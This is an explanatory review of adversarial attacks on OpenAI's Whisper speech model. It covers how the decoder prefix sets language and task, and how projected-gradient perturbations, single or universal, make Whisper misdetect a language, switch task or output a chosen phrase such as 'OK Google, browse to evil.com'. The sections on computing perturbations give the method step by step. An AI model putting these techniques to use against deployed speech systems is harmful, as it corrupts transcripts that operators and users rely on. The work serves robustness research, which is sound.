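# Adversarial control of language identification and task selection in multilingual speech models

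## How does Whisper decide which language it hears and which task to perform?

Multilingual speech models transcribe speech in many languages, and several can also translate it. Such a model often does every job with one neural network, and a few settings at the start of its output determine the language and task. Since 2022, researchers have shown that a small, computed change to the audio alone can defeat those settings, so that the model mistakes Czech for Serbian, for example, or returns an English translation when its operator asked for a transcript. Much of this work concerns Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI.

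Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English translations. OpenAI published the trained weights and code.

Whisper is no longer the most accurate open model. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, cites an average error rate of 8.1% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 on 25 European languages, against 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. But large-v3 has about 4.6 million downloads a month, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival, which Zolkepli attributes largely to its coverage (99 languages against 25) and permissive licence. A faster version had 7.8 million downloads in a month, according to its model card, OpenAI's *whisper large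 v3 turbo*. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users because they include servers that fetch the same file repeatedly, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap between Whisper and its rivals. OpenAI's hosted copy is now a legacy product, but Real Python notes that the company still directs customers to it for translation into English.

### From sound to vectors

Suppose Whisper receives a three-second clip of someone saying "Le train part à huit heures" ("The train leaves at eight o'clock"). The software around Whisper first resamples the clip to 16,000 values per second, giving 48,000 numbers, and pads it with silence to 30 seconds, the window length OpenAI used to train the network.

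A fixed calculation then turns the list into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Radford and colleagues used 80 bands on the Mel scale, which follows the way human hearing spaces pitches. They measured the energy over windows of 25 milliseconds that advance 10 milliseconds at a time, so 30 seconds of audio gives 3,000 columns. (Large-v3 uses 128 bands, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *whisper large v3*.)

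The spectrogram goes into the encoder, the first half of the network. Two small convolution layers halve its length, leaving a sequence of 1,500 elements (Palmeira Ferraz, 2023, *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*). A stack of Transformer blocks, layers in which every position can draw on every other, then turns the sequence into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Each vector holds 384 numbers in the smallest Whisper model and 1,280 in the largest. The decoder, the second half of the network, has no other access to the recording, so it can only tell French from Italian using information in these vectors.

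Every operation between the waveform and the vectors is differentiable. The attacks depend on this because it lets anyone with the weights calculate how the output would shift if any one of the 48,000 numbers changed slightly.

### The decoder prefix

The decoder writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special mark. At each step, the decoder uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens already in place to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

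The same French clip could properly lead to a French transcript or to an English translation, so the network needs some indication of which one to produce. Radford and colleagues put that indication into the token sequence itself. A few special tokens, the decoder prefix, stand before the first word of output:

| Position | To transcribe the clip | To translate the clip | What fills the position |
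|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start token | start token | always the same |
| 2 | language token: French | language token: French | the user, or automatic detection |
| 3 | task token: transcribe | task token: translate | the user; "transcribe" by default |
| 4 (optional) | no-timestamps token | no-timestamps token | the user |
| after that | Le train part à huit heures. | The train leaves at eight o'clock. | the decoder, token by token |

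*BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli et al., 2026) counts 51,865 entries in Whisper's vocabulary: 50,257 ordinary text tokens and 1,608 special tokens, including 99 for languages. Nearly all the other special tokens mark times at 20-millisecond intervals. Large-v3 adds a language token for Cantonese, bringing the number of language tokens to 100.

The task token is an ordinary entry in Whisper's vocabulary, and it gets its effect from training. Radford and colleagues trained the network to predict the language and task tokens as well as the words that followed. Over thousands of hours of training data, French text came after "French, transcribe" and English text after "French, translate". The token therefore acts as very strong evidence about what comes next, rather than switching parts of the network on or off. A model can have the token and still not translate. OpenAI's model card for the turbo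 version explains how to set the task to "translate", but according to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the Whisper package, turbo returns text in the original language even with that setting.

The training labels also explain why Whisper translates only into English. Radford and colleagues used one classifier to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the transcript. If the two languages matched, they labelled the pair as transcription. If the languages differed and the transcript was in English, they labelled it as translation. They dropped all other mismatches from the speech recognition data. Misidentifying the language could therefore also produce the wrong task label. Inspection showed that the supposed 9,000 hours of Welsh-to-English translation were mostly English speech with English captions, which the audio classifier had labelled as Welsh.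 Those examples should have been labelled as English transcription, and Whisper translated Welsh much worse than the amount of data would suggest.

Whisper translates only into English, so its prefix has no position for an output language. Its language token indicates the language spoken, whereas the language token in Seamless, Meta's family of translation models, indicates the language to be written.

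Four of the smaller Whisper models also come in English-only versions, which have no language detection and only transcribe English. Attacks on the choice of language or task therefore apply only to the multilingual models.

### Language detection as a single decoder step

If the user names the language, the software writes that language's token into the prefix without using the audio. Many users leave the setting blank. A copy of OpenAI's decoding code on Hugging Face, *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, handles this case by first building a prefix with English as a placeholder in the language position. It runs the encoder on the audio, gives the decoder only the start token, and reads the scores for the next token. It then sets the score of every non-language token to minus infinity, picks the language token with the highest score, and writes it over the placeholder.

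If *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) is the decoder's score for language ℓ on audio *x*, and *L* is the set of language tokens, the probability of each language is a softmax over those scores:

$$p(\ell \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_\ell(x)}}{\sum_{k \in L} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The table below gives a worked example of this for the French clip, before and after a small change to the audio. All the numbers are invented, and the example assumes that only four language tokens exist.

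| Language token | Score, original clip | Probability | Score, altered clip | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 9.0 | 87% | 7.4 | 37% |
| Italian | 6.5 | 7% | 6.5 | 15% |
| English | 6.0 | 4% | 7.6 | 45% |
| Spanish | 5.0 | 2% | 5.0 | 3% |

English is the most probable language for the altered clip, with a probability below 50%. The program writes only the most probable language into the prefix, so a probability of 45% puts the same token there as 99% would. An attacker therefore only has to make English slightly more probable than every other language.

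Because the masking step rules out every token except the language tokens, detection always returns some language, even for silence or for speech in a language that has no token. Radford and colleagues trained the network to produce a "no speech" token after the start token when a segment contains no speech, but the mask rules out that token too.

The package also uses at most the first 30 seconds of a recording to detect its language, according to Mintlify's *language detection*, so the rest of an hour-long file doesn't affect the label.

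Whisper detects the language with the same encoder, decoder and weights that it uses to write the transcript, so the "language detection module" mentioned in some papers is not a separate component. The program can reuse the encoder's vectors from one job to the next. *Project MOSLA* (2024), which recorded people learning a second language, offers a little evidence that the decoder's role in detection matters. It compared a simple classifier on top of the encoder with Whisper's own method of taking one decoder step, after fine-tuning both, and the decoder step identified languages better. Its hypothesis is that the decoder had already learned part of the skill in its original training.

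### What an attacker can change

Once the prefix is complete, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible output text. Writing *y* for the text, *y*<sub>m</sub> for its *m*-th token and *x* for the audio:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{prefix}) = \prod_{m} P(y_m \mid y_{<m},\, x,\, \text{prefix})$$

Each token's probability depends on the audio, the prefix and the tokens before it. With the weights fixed, changing the output text therefore requires editing the prefix or the audio.

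Whoever runs the software can easily edit the prefix, but an attacker is usually someone else, such as a person who uploads a video or speaks on a call. The operator's server builds the prefix in these cases. Raina and Gales (2024) assume in *Controlling Whisper* that the attacker can change only the audio, not the special tokens.

That restriction is weaker than it looks, because the audio enters the formula twice when language detection is automatic. It determines the language token in the prefix, and it also directly influences every token of the text. A language confusion attack uses the first route. It makes the model detect the wrong language, and the resulting language token degrades the transcript. A task-switching attack has to use the second route, since Whisper never infers the task from the audio in normal use. The prefix still contains the "transcribe" token, and the audio has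 to outweigh it. An operator who fixes the language token therefore blocks only the first route.

### Perturbations and how attackers compute them

A perturbation is a change that an attacker computes and makes to the audio to alter the model's output. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a second waveform δ to the recording *x* sample by sample, so the model receives *x* + δ. The perturbation can also be a short sound placed before the speech.

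The usual way to find one requires white-box access: the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients with respect to the audio. For Whisper this is no obstacle, as anyone can download the weights. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the one wanted. To make a French clip register as English, the natural loss is −log *p*(English | *x* + δ). Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats two operations:

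$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \eta\, \nabla_\delta\, \text{loss}(x+\delta), \qquad \text{then shrink } \delta \text{ until } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The first step moves all the samples a small amount (η) in the direction that lowers the loss. The second, the projection, keeps the perturbation within a size limit ε. If the limit applies to the overall norm (the square root of the sum of squared samples), the projection scales down the whole perturbation when it is too large. If the limit applies to the largest single sample, the projection clips each sample of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. An attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong, without producing a particular output, uses the same procedure to increase the loss for the correct text.

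Researchers mostly report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, define it as

$$\text{SNR} = 20\left(\log_{10}\|x\| - \log_{10}\|\delta\|\right)$$

A higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. At 45 dB, the ratio of the perturbation's norm to the speech's is 10<sup>−45/20</sup>, or about 0.0056. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the loudest sound the file can hold, the perturbation's is about 0.00056. At 40 dB the ratio is 0.01, and at 35 dB it is about 0.018. SNR is an average over the whole clip and ignores what people can hear, so a perturbation that speech would cover may still be audible in a pause. SNR is also of little use for a sound that comes before the speech, where Raina and Gales instead limit the duration and peak amplitude.

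Random noise at these levels would barely affect Whisper's accuracy. Olivier and Raj compared white noise with PGD perturbations on English sentences, using the multilingual medium-sized model, which got 1.5% of words wrong on clean audio. White noise as strong as the speech (0 dB) raised that to 36.5%. A PGD perturbation at 35 dB, with roughly a fifty-sixth of the noise's amplitude, raised it to 49.5%. PGD does more damage because it sets the direction of each change so that the effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes to tens of thousands of samples mostly cancel out. Whisper's tolerance of background noise therefore doesn't show how well it resists an attack.

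A perturbation computed this way fits only one recording, and Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes on a data-centre GPU to compute one for a typical sentence. With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't have to repeat the computation for each recording. The attacker minimises the average loss over a set of training recordings to produce a single fixed sound meant to work on any recording. A fair test uses recordings outside that training set.

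### Scores for the damage

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of transcript accuracy. It is the minimum number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into a correct reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. If Whisper drops the "à" from the six-word French sentence, the WER is 1/6, or 17%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. Twelve wrong words in place of those six would give a WER of 200%. Spelling and punctuation conventions also affect the rate. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half on some datasets, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

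WER is also a poor measure when the output changes language. Suppose an attack makes Whisper translate French speech as "The train leaves at eight o'clock". Only the word "train" matches the French reference, so even a perfect translation gets a WER of 83%, much as gibberish would.

Researchers score translations with BLEU and COMET. BLEU counts how many runs of one to four words the output shares with a reference translation, penalises outputs that are too short and gives a score from 0 to 100. COMET is a neural network trained on human judgements of translation quality, so it can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would mark down. In Raina and Gales's tests without an attack, the medium-sized Whisper scored 17.4 on BLEU and 51.0 on COMET when it translated French test clips into English. When it transcribed the same clips in French, its output scored 0.42 and 14.9 against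 the English references.

Raina and Gales add a more direct measure, P(en), the probability that an output is in English according to a separate text classifier. In the same two baselines, it averaged 100% for the translations and 0% for the transcripts. P(en) measures only the language of the output, so a model that produced the same English sentence for every French clip would also score 100%.

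## What happens when Whisper is given the wrong language and the audio is untouched?

An attack on language detection puts the wrong language token in Whisper's decoder prefix, and much of the harm depends on how the model responds to that token. Anyone running the model can measure this effect separately by setting the wrong language manually and leaving the audio unchanged.

Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tested this on Mandarin and English with the large version of Whisper. They used conversations from two datasets, ASCEND, which has bilingual speakers with various Chinese dialects, and SEAME, which has speakers in Singapore and Malaysia. The error rates below are per character for Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words, and per word for English.

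| Speech | Collection | Error rate, right token | Error rate, wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | ASCEND | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| English | ASCEND | 31.5% | 93.1% |
| Mandarin | SEAME | 26.3% | 99.3% |
| English | SEAME | 33.8% | 97.4% |

Nonsense and a good translation would both score this badly, so Peng and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that Whisper was often translating. When one SEAME speaker said "then did you realise the performances", Whisper, with automatic language detection, output a Mandarin sentence that means much the same. This was odd because OpenAI had trained Whisper to translate only into English.

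### Translation with the "transcribe" token

Peng and colleagues then directly tested translation out of English. To get German from English speech, they set the language token to German and the task token to "transcribe", and compared this with the more obvious choice of German and "translate". The table gives BLEU scores for both settings and for a system that other researchers had trained for the purpose.

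| Setting | English to German | English to Russian | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language, "transcribe" | 18.1 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Target language, "translate" | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Purpose-trained system | 32.4 | 20.0 | 23.1 |

Peng and colleagues obtained these scores with a restricted decoder vocabulary, allowing only Cyrillic tokens for Russian and only the more frequent tokens of the target language for German and French. Without the restriction, the "transcribe" setting generally scored lower, and the "translate" setting produced only English. Larger models generally translated better.

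The training data may explain why the "transcribe" token works here. In the transcription examples, the language token matched both the speech and the text, so the network could not learn which of the two it specified. In the translation examples, the text was always English, whatever the language token. Training never covered a mismatch between the token and the speech, and when one occurs, the network tends to write in the token's language. Peng and colleagues suggest that it can do this with some skill because words and phrases with related meanings lie close together in its internal vectors, whatever their language.

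The language and task tokens in the prefix are therefore not independent. The "transcribe" token reliably produces a transcript only when the language token matches the speech. A language confusion attack can change the task as well, even though "transcribe" stays in the prefix. If Whisper labels French speech as English, it could plausibly output an English translation.

### Two language tokens at once

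Many speakers of Mandarin and English use both in one sentence, and no single language token fits such speech. Peng and colleagues put both tokens in the prefix, one after the other, although OpenAI had never trained Whisper on such a prefix. On SEAME, the overall error rate fell from 45.3%, when Whisper chose between the two languages, to 36.9% with both tokens. On ASCEND, it fell only slightly, from 22.1% to 21.3%.

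Most of the SEAME gain came from sentences wholly in English. With automatic detection, Whisper got 85.5% of their words wrong, against 33.8% with the English token fixed and 44.7% with both tokens. Peng and colleagues had limited detection to English and Mandarin, but Whisper evidently still mistook much of this English for Mandarin. They suspected that the speakers' accents were the cause.

*Do Prompts Really Prompt?* (Yang et al., 2024) repeated the two-token test on the newer large-v3, but with one wrong token. For speech that mixed Mandarin and English, for example, the tokens were Mandarin and Spanish. On one test set, this raised the error rate from 26.8% to 54.2%. Whisper wrote far more Mandarin, not Spanish, and turned "Let's 趁机 take some pictures" into a sentence entirely in Mandarin. (趁机 means roughly "take the chance to".) The result was similar but milder for speech that mixed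 French and English.

Yang and colleagues conclude that Whisper can ignore a wrong token because the encoder's vectors contain no trace of Spanish, so the decoder relies on the Mandarin token. This is plausible, but swapping English for Spanish also removed the English token, which could explain the shift to Mandarin by itself. Peng and colleagues had already found that using only the Mandarin token raised the error rate on ASCEND from 21.3% to 32.6%. The test does show that the audio limits the language token's influence. A wrong token affects the output language much less when a correct one is also given.

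### Written prompts have less influence

Whisper's prefix can also include text before the start token. During training, this text was the transcript of the preceding audio, but users can supply their own. Some write instructions or describe the topic, hoping Whisper will use the information.

Yang and colleagues tested ten prompt templates, such as "This utterance is about arts". They filled in the right topic or a wrong one and counted how often the right topic gave the lowest error rate. On an English collection with four topics, it did so 17.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On a collection with five topics, the figure was 22% for Mandarin speech and 30% for English, compared with 20% by chance. Prompts with the right topic also did slightly worse on average than no prompt. On the four-topic collection, they raised the word error rate from 4.3% to 5.5%. Unexpectedly, Whisper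 transcribed Mandarin speech more accurately after English prompts (13.2% errors) than after Mandarin ones (15.6%).

Later results are mostly consistent with this. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025) gave Whisper-small the correct transcript as its prompt, and accuracy barely changed. A misleading prompt didn't reliably reduce it either. However, *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) cites an air-traffic-control study in which prompts roughly halved the WER of two Whisper models.

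Prompts seem better at setting a style than at giving Whisper instructions. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the prompt "include filler words um uh" raised the share of fillers Whisper transcribed from 2.5% to 40.8%, but Whisper may have copied the "um" and "uh" in the prompt rather than followed the instruction. Another prompt in the same tests led it to insert "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase", which the speaker never said. An operator therefore can't count on a written instruction to correct a wrong language token.

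### How the transcripts go wrong

Translation is one of several ways a transcript can fail. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, documented many of the others by running seven sizes of Whisper on ten languages, always with the correct language token. The table lists some of these failures alongside the translation Peng and colleagues found.

| Failure | Speech | What Whisper wrote | Language setting |
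|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | English: "then did you realise the performances" | a Mandarin sentence with much the same meaning | automatic |
| Wrong script | Malayalam | text mainly in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, for 90% of utterances (large-v3) | Malayalam |
| Phonetic respelling | Bengali | "Jarmaneer on ek bekkara khabar" (base) | Bengali |
| Repetition | Somali | a short phrase or single token over and over, for a WER of 458% (tiny) | Somali |
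| Invented text | Georgian | "Welcome to my channel" (tiny or base) | Georgian |

Four of the five failures occurred with the right token, so they alone don't show that Whisper mistook the language, let alone that someone attacked it. An attack study has to compare the transcript of each altered recording with the transcript of the original.

Whisper often writes some languages in the wrong script. In 20 of Rahman's 70 combinations of model and language, less than a tenth of the characters were in the expected script. This rate isn't typical, because Rahman chose six of the ten languages expecting trouble. Newer versions do better, and large-v3 failed this badly only on Malayalam. It still fails partially on other languages. In *The TTS-STT Flywheel* (2026), only 46% to 71% of its output for Telugu speech was in Telugu script, depending on the test set. Two models from Meta, MMS-1B and SeamlessM4T-v2,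 wrote at least 99% of their characters in the expected script in all ten of Rahman's languages, so the speech itself isn't the cause.

Rahman's measure also doesn't distinguish between languages that share a script. Large-v3 gets a perfect score on Pashto because its output is in Arabic-based letters. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) separates written Pashto from Arabic, Dari and Urdu, and finds that no Whisper model wrote Pashto in more than 0.8% of utterances.

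Whisper also repeats and invents text when there is no confusion about language. Zolkepli played it clips in which a sound recurred a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, the turbo version wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained, while large-v3 was still accurate at its 95th percentile. Zolkepli also found that large-v3 wrote words for 62% of clips of room tone with no speech and 97% of clips of music. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, found that 4 of 16 transcripts of mock clinical interviews contained a sentence nobody had said.

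Their work also shows that a mismatch between the language token and the speech can be harmless. Swiss German has no token of its own, and Whisper turns it into Standard German, so that "und das isch schlächt" becomes "Und das ist schlecht" ("And that is bad"). Dolev and colleagues regard this as translation. It is also what Swiss users normally want, since they write in Standard German. The WER on their largest test set was 23%, compared with 90% or more for Mandarin and English with the wrong token. How much a wrong token raises the WER probably depends heavily on how different the two languages are.

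### How often Whisper mistakes the language by itself

In 2022, Radford and colleagues tested language detection on FLEURS, which contains sentences read aloud in 102 languages. Their best Whisper model named the right language for 64.5% of the recordings. It had no training data for 20 of the languages and could not have got those right. On the other 82, it was correct 80.3% of the time.

Accuracy averaged over languages is a poor guide to accuracy for a particular speaker. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) tested Whisper-small on up to a thousand English recordings per accent. The model recognised 98.5% of the American recordings as English, but only 75.2% of the Singaporean and 61.4% of the Malaysian ones. This fits what Peng and colleagues suspected about SEAME three years earlier, although they used a much larger model.

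The amount of training data also matters, but it doesn't fully predict how well Whisper handles a language. In *Beyond WER*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) set out to study how confidently large-v2 picks each token in 20 languages, from German (13,344 hours of training data) to Basque (21 hours). Confidence rose with the number of hours. They had to drop Uzbek, Swahili and Danish in pilot tests because Whisper often mistook them for other languages or spelled them in non-standard ways. Danish was a surprise because Liang and colleagues count it among the languages with more training data. They don't report how often these mistakes occurred.

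Whisper has even more trouble with speech that has no language token. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) tested three sizes of Whisper on Cameroon Pidgin English and on Camfranglais, a Cameroonian mixture that draws on French and English. Among other errors, the models misidentified languages and produced many transcripts in the wrong script.

These rates are the baseline for judging an attack. If a model already mislabels 39% of Malaysian English, an attack that raises that to 60% has added 21 percentage points. The baseline is much closer to zero in studies that use clear recordings of languages with plenty of training data.

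### Recordings in two languages

When a recording changes language partway through, a single language label can be correct for only part of it. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by joining pairs of clips in different languages, with a 0.3-second pause between them. They counted a language as lost if the transcript contained less than 20% of its words. They tested large-v3 on their own server and OpenAI's hosted streaming version of Whisper.

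| Recordings | Language setting | Lost a language, large-v3 | Lost a language, OpenAI's streaming Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and another language (100) | both languages | 45% | 11% |
| | English only | 87% | 12% |
| | automatic | 49% | 10% |
| Two other languages (300) | both languages | 87% | 11% |
| | automatic | 88% | 11% |

Large-v3 usually left a gap in the transcript in place of speech in the unselected language. But when only English was selected, it translated the other language into English in 18% of cases, a behaviour Peng and colleagues had also found in an older version. These translations are hard to notice because they leave no gap.

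OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of Whisper its streaming service uses or how the service divides the audio, so the reason for its better results is unclear. Those results still show that a product built on Whisper need not lose a language this often. It is also hard to generalise from the joined clips, because the speaker and the recording conditions change along with the language.

Whisper has similar trouble when speakers switch languages naturally. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tested it on two collections of such speech, including SwitchLingua. In about 5% of recordings, Whisper chose a language that wasn't present, mostly Urdu in place of Hindi. In the rest, it tended to lose words outside the language it had picked, and on SwitchLingua it usually translated them. In the same study, editing the encoder's vectors changed which language Whisper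 picked, and the transcript changed to match.

Zolkepli is more favourable, writing that people who transcribe Malaysian speech choose Whisper because it can handle a change of language mid-clip and doesn't lock onto the first one. He reports this as practitioners' experience and gives no measurement. The figures from Mansoor and colleagues are evidence against this as a general rule, although they didn't test Malay.

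## How can a faint perturbation make Whisper detect the wrong language?

Olivier and Raj's 2022 paper, subtitled *Fooling Whisper with adversarial examples*, compared PGD with white noise and also attacked Whisper's language detection. In this language confusion attack, they computed changes to the audio that made Whisper detect a language they chose, such as Serbian for Czech speech, without choosing the text it would output. They then measured how much worse the transcripts became.

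### One iteration of the attack

Olivier and Raj used PGD to make the target language as probable as possible while keeping the perturbation small. If *t* is the target language, the attacker looks for

$$\min_\delta\; -\log p(t \mid x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SNR} \ge 45\ \text{dB}$$

The attacker minimises the cross-entropy loss on the language token. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to predict that token by adjusting the weights until the right language became probable. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, sets a wrong language as the target, and adjusts the audio until that language becomes probable.

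Take the three-second French clip again, with English as the target and the same invented scores. One iteration has four steps:

1. The attacker adds the current perturbation to the clip, runs the encoder, gives the decoder only the start token and reads the scores of the language tokens.
2. The scores give the loss. At the start, English has a probability of about 4.3%, so the loss is −ln 0.043, or 3.1.
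3. The program works backwards through the decoder, the encoder and the spectrogram to find how the loss would change with each of the 48,000 samples.
4. The program moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the perturbation's norm is now more than 0.0056 times the speech's, which is the 45 dB limit, the program scales the perturbation down.

The third step starts from the language scores, where the gradient has a simple form:

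$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_\ell} = \begin{cases} p(\ell) - 1 & \text{if } \ell = t \\ p(\ell) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the French clip, this is −0.96 for English, 0.87 for French, 0.07 for Italian and 0.02 for Spanish. The attack therefore consists almost entirely of raising the English score and lowering the French one. In the earlier example, the English score rose by 1.6 and the French score fell by 1.6, which put English ahead and cut the loss to 0.8. If the rise in the English score is spread evenly over the clip, each sample contributes only about 0.00003.

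Olivier and Raj ran 30 iterations per recording. The loss keeps falling after the target language becomes the most probable, so later iterations may raise its probability from 45% to nearly 100%. This doesn't change the prefix, but it could affect the transcript, because the extra iterations push the encoder's vectors further from those of ordinary French speech.

### Why a language is an easier target than a sentence

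Olivier and Raj also made Whisper write a whole sentence of their choice. According to the page for their released audio, Olivier's *whisper adversarial examples*, the sentence was "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This attack took 2,000 iterations and about 25 minutes per recording. At that pace, 30 iterations would take about 23 seconds.

Changing the detected language is easier than making Whisper output a chosen sentence, because language detection is a single choice among 99 tokens. To force a sentence, one perturbation has to make each target token score higher than about 50,000 others. If it fails on an early token, Whisper predicts the later ones from the wrong text.

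The whole recording can also contribute to the choice of language. A perturbation that makes a vowel sound slightly less French to the model helps the attacker wherever that vowel occurs. To make Whisper output "evil.com" from a recording about train times, the attacker instead has to override the speaker's words with specific ones.

One wrong language token can then spoil the entire transcript without any further work by the attacker.

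### Damage in seven languages

Olivier and Raj tested the attack on the medium-sized Whisper model, which has 769 million parameters. They took 100 sentences in each of seven languages from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. They then pushed each sentence towards English, Tagalog and Serbian in turn. The damage was greatest in the languages with the least training data:

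| Language spoken | Training data, relative to the others | Result at 45 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian, Lithuanian | least | WER above 100% |
| Czech, Danish, Indonesian | intermediate | WER of 75% or more in the worst cases |
| Italian, English | most | WER up by 16 to 60 percentage points |

The last row gives increases, while the others give error rates that include the mistakes Whisper would have made anyway. This exaggerates the contrast. Radford and colleagues found that the medium model gets about 10% of words wrong on English Common Voice recordings. If Olivier and Raj's English sentences were similar, an increase of 16 points would bring the WER to 26%, and one of 60 points would bring it to 70%, close to the 75% in the row above.

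Even without an attack, Whisper makes more mistakes in languages with little training data, so some of the errors in Armenian and Lithuanian are not due to the attack.

A few very long transcripts can push the WER above 100%, so an average that high doesn't mean that every transcript was useless. Suppose the 100 sentences have ten words each, or 1,000 in total. If Whisper starts repeating itself on one sentence and writes 200 extra words, that alone adds 20 percentage points to the WER. Whisper sometimes does this even with the right language token.

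A perturbation could plausibly do more damage in languages with less training data, for either of two reasons. Whisper may be less confident in identifying a language when it was trained on little speech in that language, so a perturbation of a given size changes the label more often. Or the label may change equally often, but the decoder may be worse at recovering the right words once it has the wrong language token. The difference matters to an attacker because in the first case a slightly larger perturbation could do as much damage in Italian as in Armenian, which has less training data, whereas in the second case it might not.

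Seven languages are too few to establish how strong the link is. English is also an extreme case, with about 438,000 hours of Whisper's training data, while the other 96 languages average about 1,200 hours each. Danish may not fit the pattern well either, since Liang and colleagues had trouble with its detection.

The choice of target language also affected the damage, and Olivier and Raj could not explain how. A related target language might do less harm, since Whisper handles Swiss German reasonably well with the German token. The languages tested include two related pairs, Czech and Serbian (both Slavic) and Indonesian and Tagalog (both Austronesian). But English also differs from the other two targets because it has far more training data and is the only language into which OpenAI trained Whisper to translate. Three target languages are too few to separate these influences.

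### One perturbation for many recordings

Olivier and Raj also made a universal version of the attack, with Serbian as the target. They computed one 30-second perturbation from 70 training sentences:

$$\min_\delta\; \frac{1}{70}\sum_{i=1}^{70} -\log p(\text{Serbian} \mid x_i+\delta)$$

The idea already existed in speech recognition, as the title of *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) indicates. Olivier and Raj added the language token as a target.

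The universal perturbation raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points at an SNR of about 40 dB. Its amplitude relative to the speech was about 1.8 times that of the perturbations made for single recordings. A universal perturbation would be expected to be less efficient, because it can't be tailored to a particular voice or sentence.

The SNR also varies between recordings. The perturbation stays the same, so a recording with twice the amplitude has an SNR 6 dB higher. Quiet recordings are probably easier to attack, but the perturbation is also easier to hear in them.

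Model size may matter too. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) found that universal perturbations designed to spoil the transcript directly worked better across recordings on the larger versions of Whisper than on the smaller ones. If the same is true of attacks on language detection, the large models would be more vulnerable than the medium one that Olivier and Raj attacked.

Whisper detects the language from the first 30 seconds of audio, so an attacker who perturbed only those seconds of an hour-long file could put the wrong language token in the prefix for the entire transcription. Olivier and Raj tested single sentences, so the damage to a long recording's transcript is unknown.

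### Wrong token or altered audio?

Olivier and Raj attribute the damage to the fooled language detector. Their attack, however, changes two things at once: the language token in the prefix, and the audio that the decoder draws on for every word. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need all four of these combinations:

| | Right language token | Wrong language token |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio | Whisper's ordinary errors | the manual test by Peng and colleagues |
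| Altered audio | missing | the language confusion attack |

In the manual test, a wrong token alone did enough damage to account for Olivier and Raj's results. But Peng and colleagues used different languages and a larger model, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the damage in Olivier and Raj's results came from the token.

Altered audio can also cause transcription errors by itself, as Olivier and Raj showed with 35 dB perturbations aimed at English transcripts. For the language attack, they used perturbations with less than a third of that amplitude and optimised them for a different purpose. The direct effect of these perturbations on the words is probably much smaller, but not necessarily zero.

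As a partial control, Olivier and Raj pushed English speech towards English, and the transcripts were unharmed. This suggests that a computed perturbation at 45 dB does not always ruin a transcript. The result is weaker evidence about perturbations that push speech away from its own language, because those move the encoder's vectors in a different direction.

The control perturbation may also have been smaller. If Whisper already gives English a probability of 99%, the gradient on the English score is only −0.01, compared with −0.96 for the French clip. Some versions of PGD rescale the gradient so that every step has the same size, but without that rescaling, the control audio would barely change.

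Olivier and Raj found that the outputs mixed the true language with the target language. If the language token alone determined the output language, the text would be in the target language throughout. The mixture suggests that the sounds of the true language still had some influence, but it could come from a wrong token, altered vectors or both.

*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* provides the best evidence that the wrong language token causes most of the harm. When Whisper had the correct token, an edit to the encoder's vectors raised the character error rate by only 2 percentage points. That edit was not an attack through the audio, so it can't supply the result missing from the table.

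Anyone can now fill that gap by running the altered recordings in Olivier's dataset with the true language set and measuring how much damage remains. The dataset contains altered recordings for all seven languages, along with the originals, but the example code on its page doesn't specify a language. The result matters to operators because setting the language by hand protects a transcript only from damage caused by the language token.

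### Later versions of Whisper and other language detectors

No published study appears to have repeated the language confusion attack on large-v2, large-v3 or the turbo version. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a shift in attacks against Whisper from perturbations for single recordings to universal sounds that silence the model or manipulate its output. Raina and Gales, for instance, attacked the choice of task instead of language.

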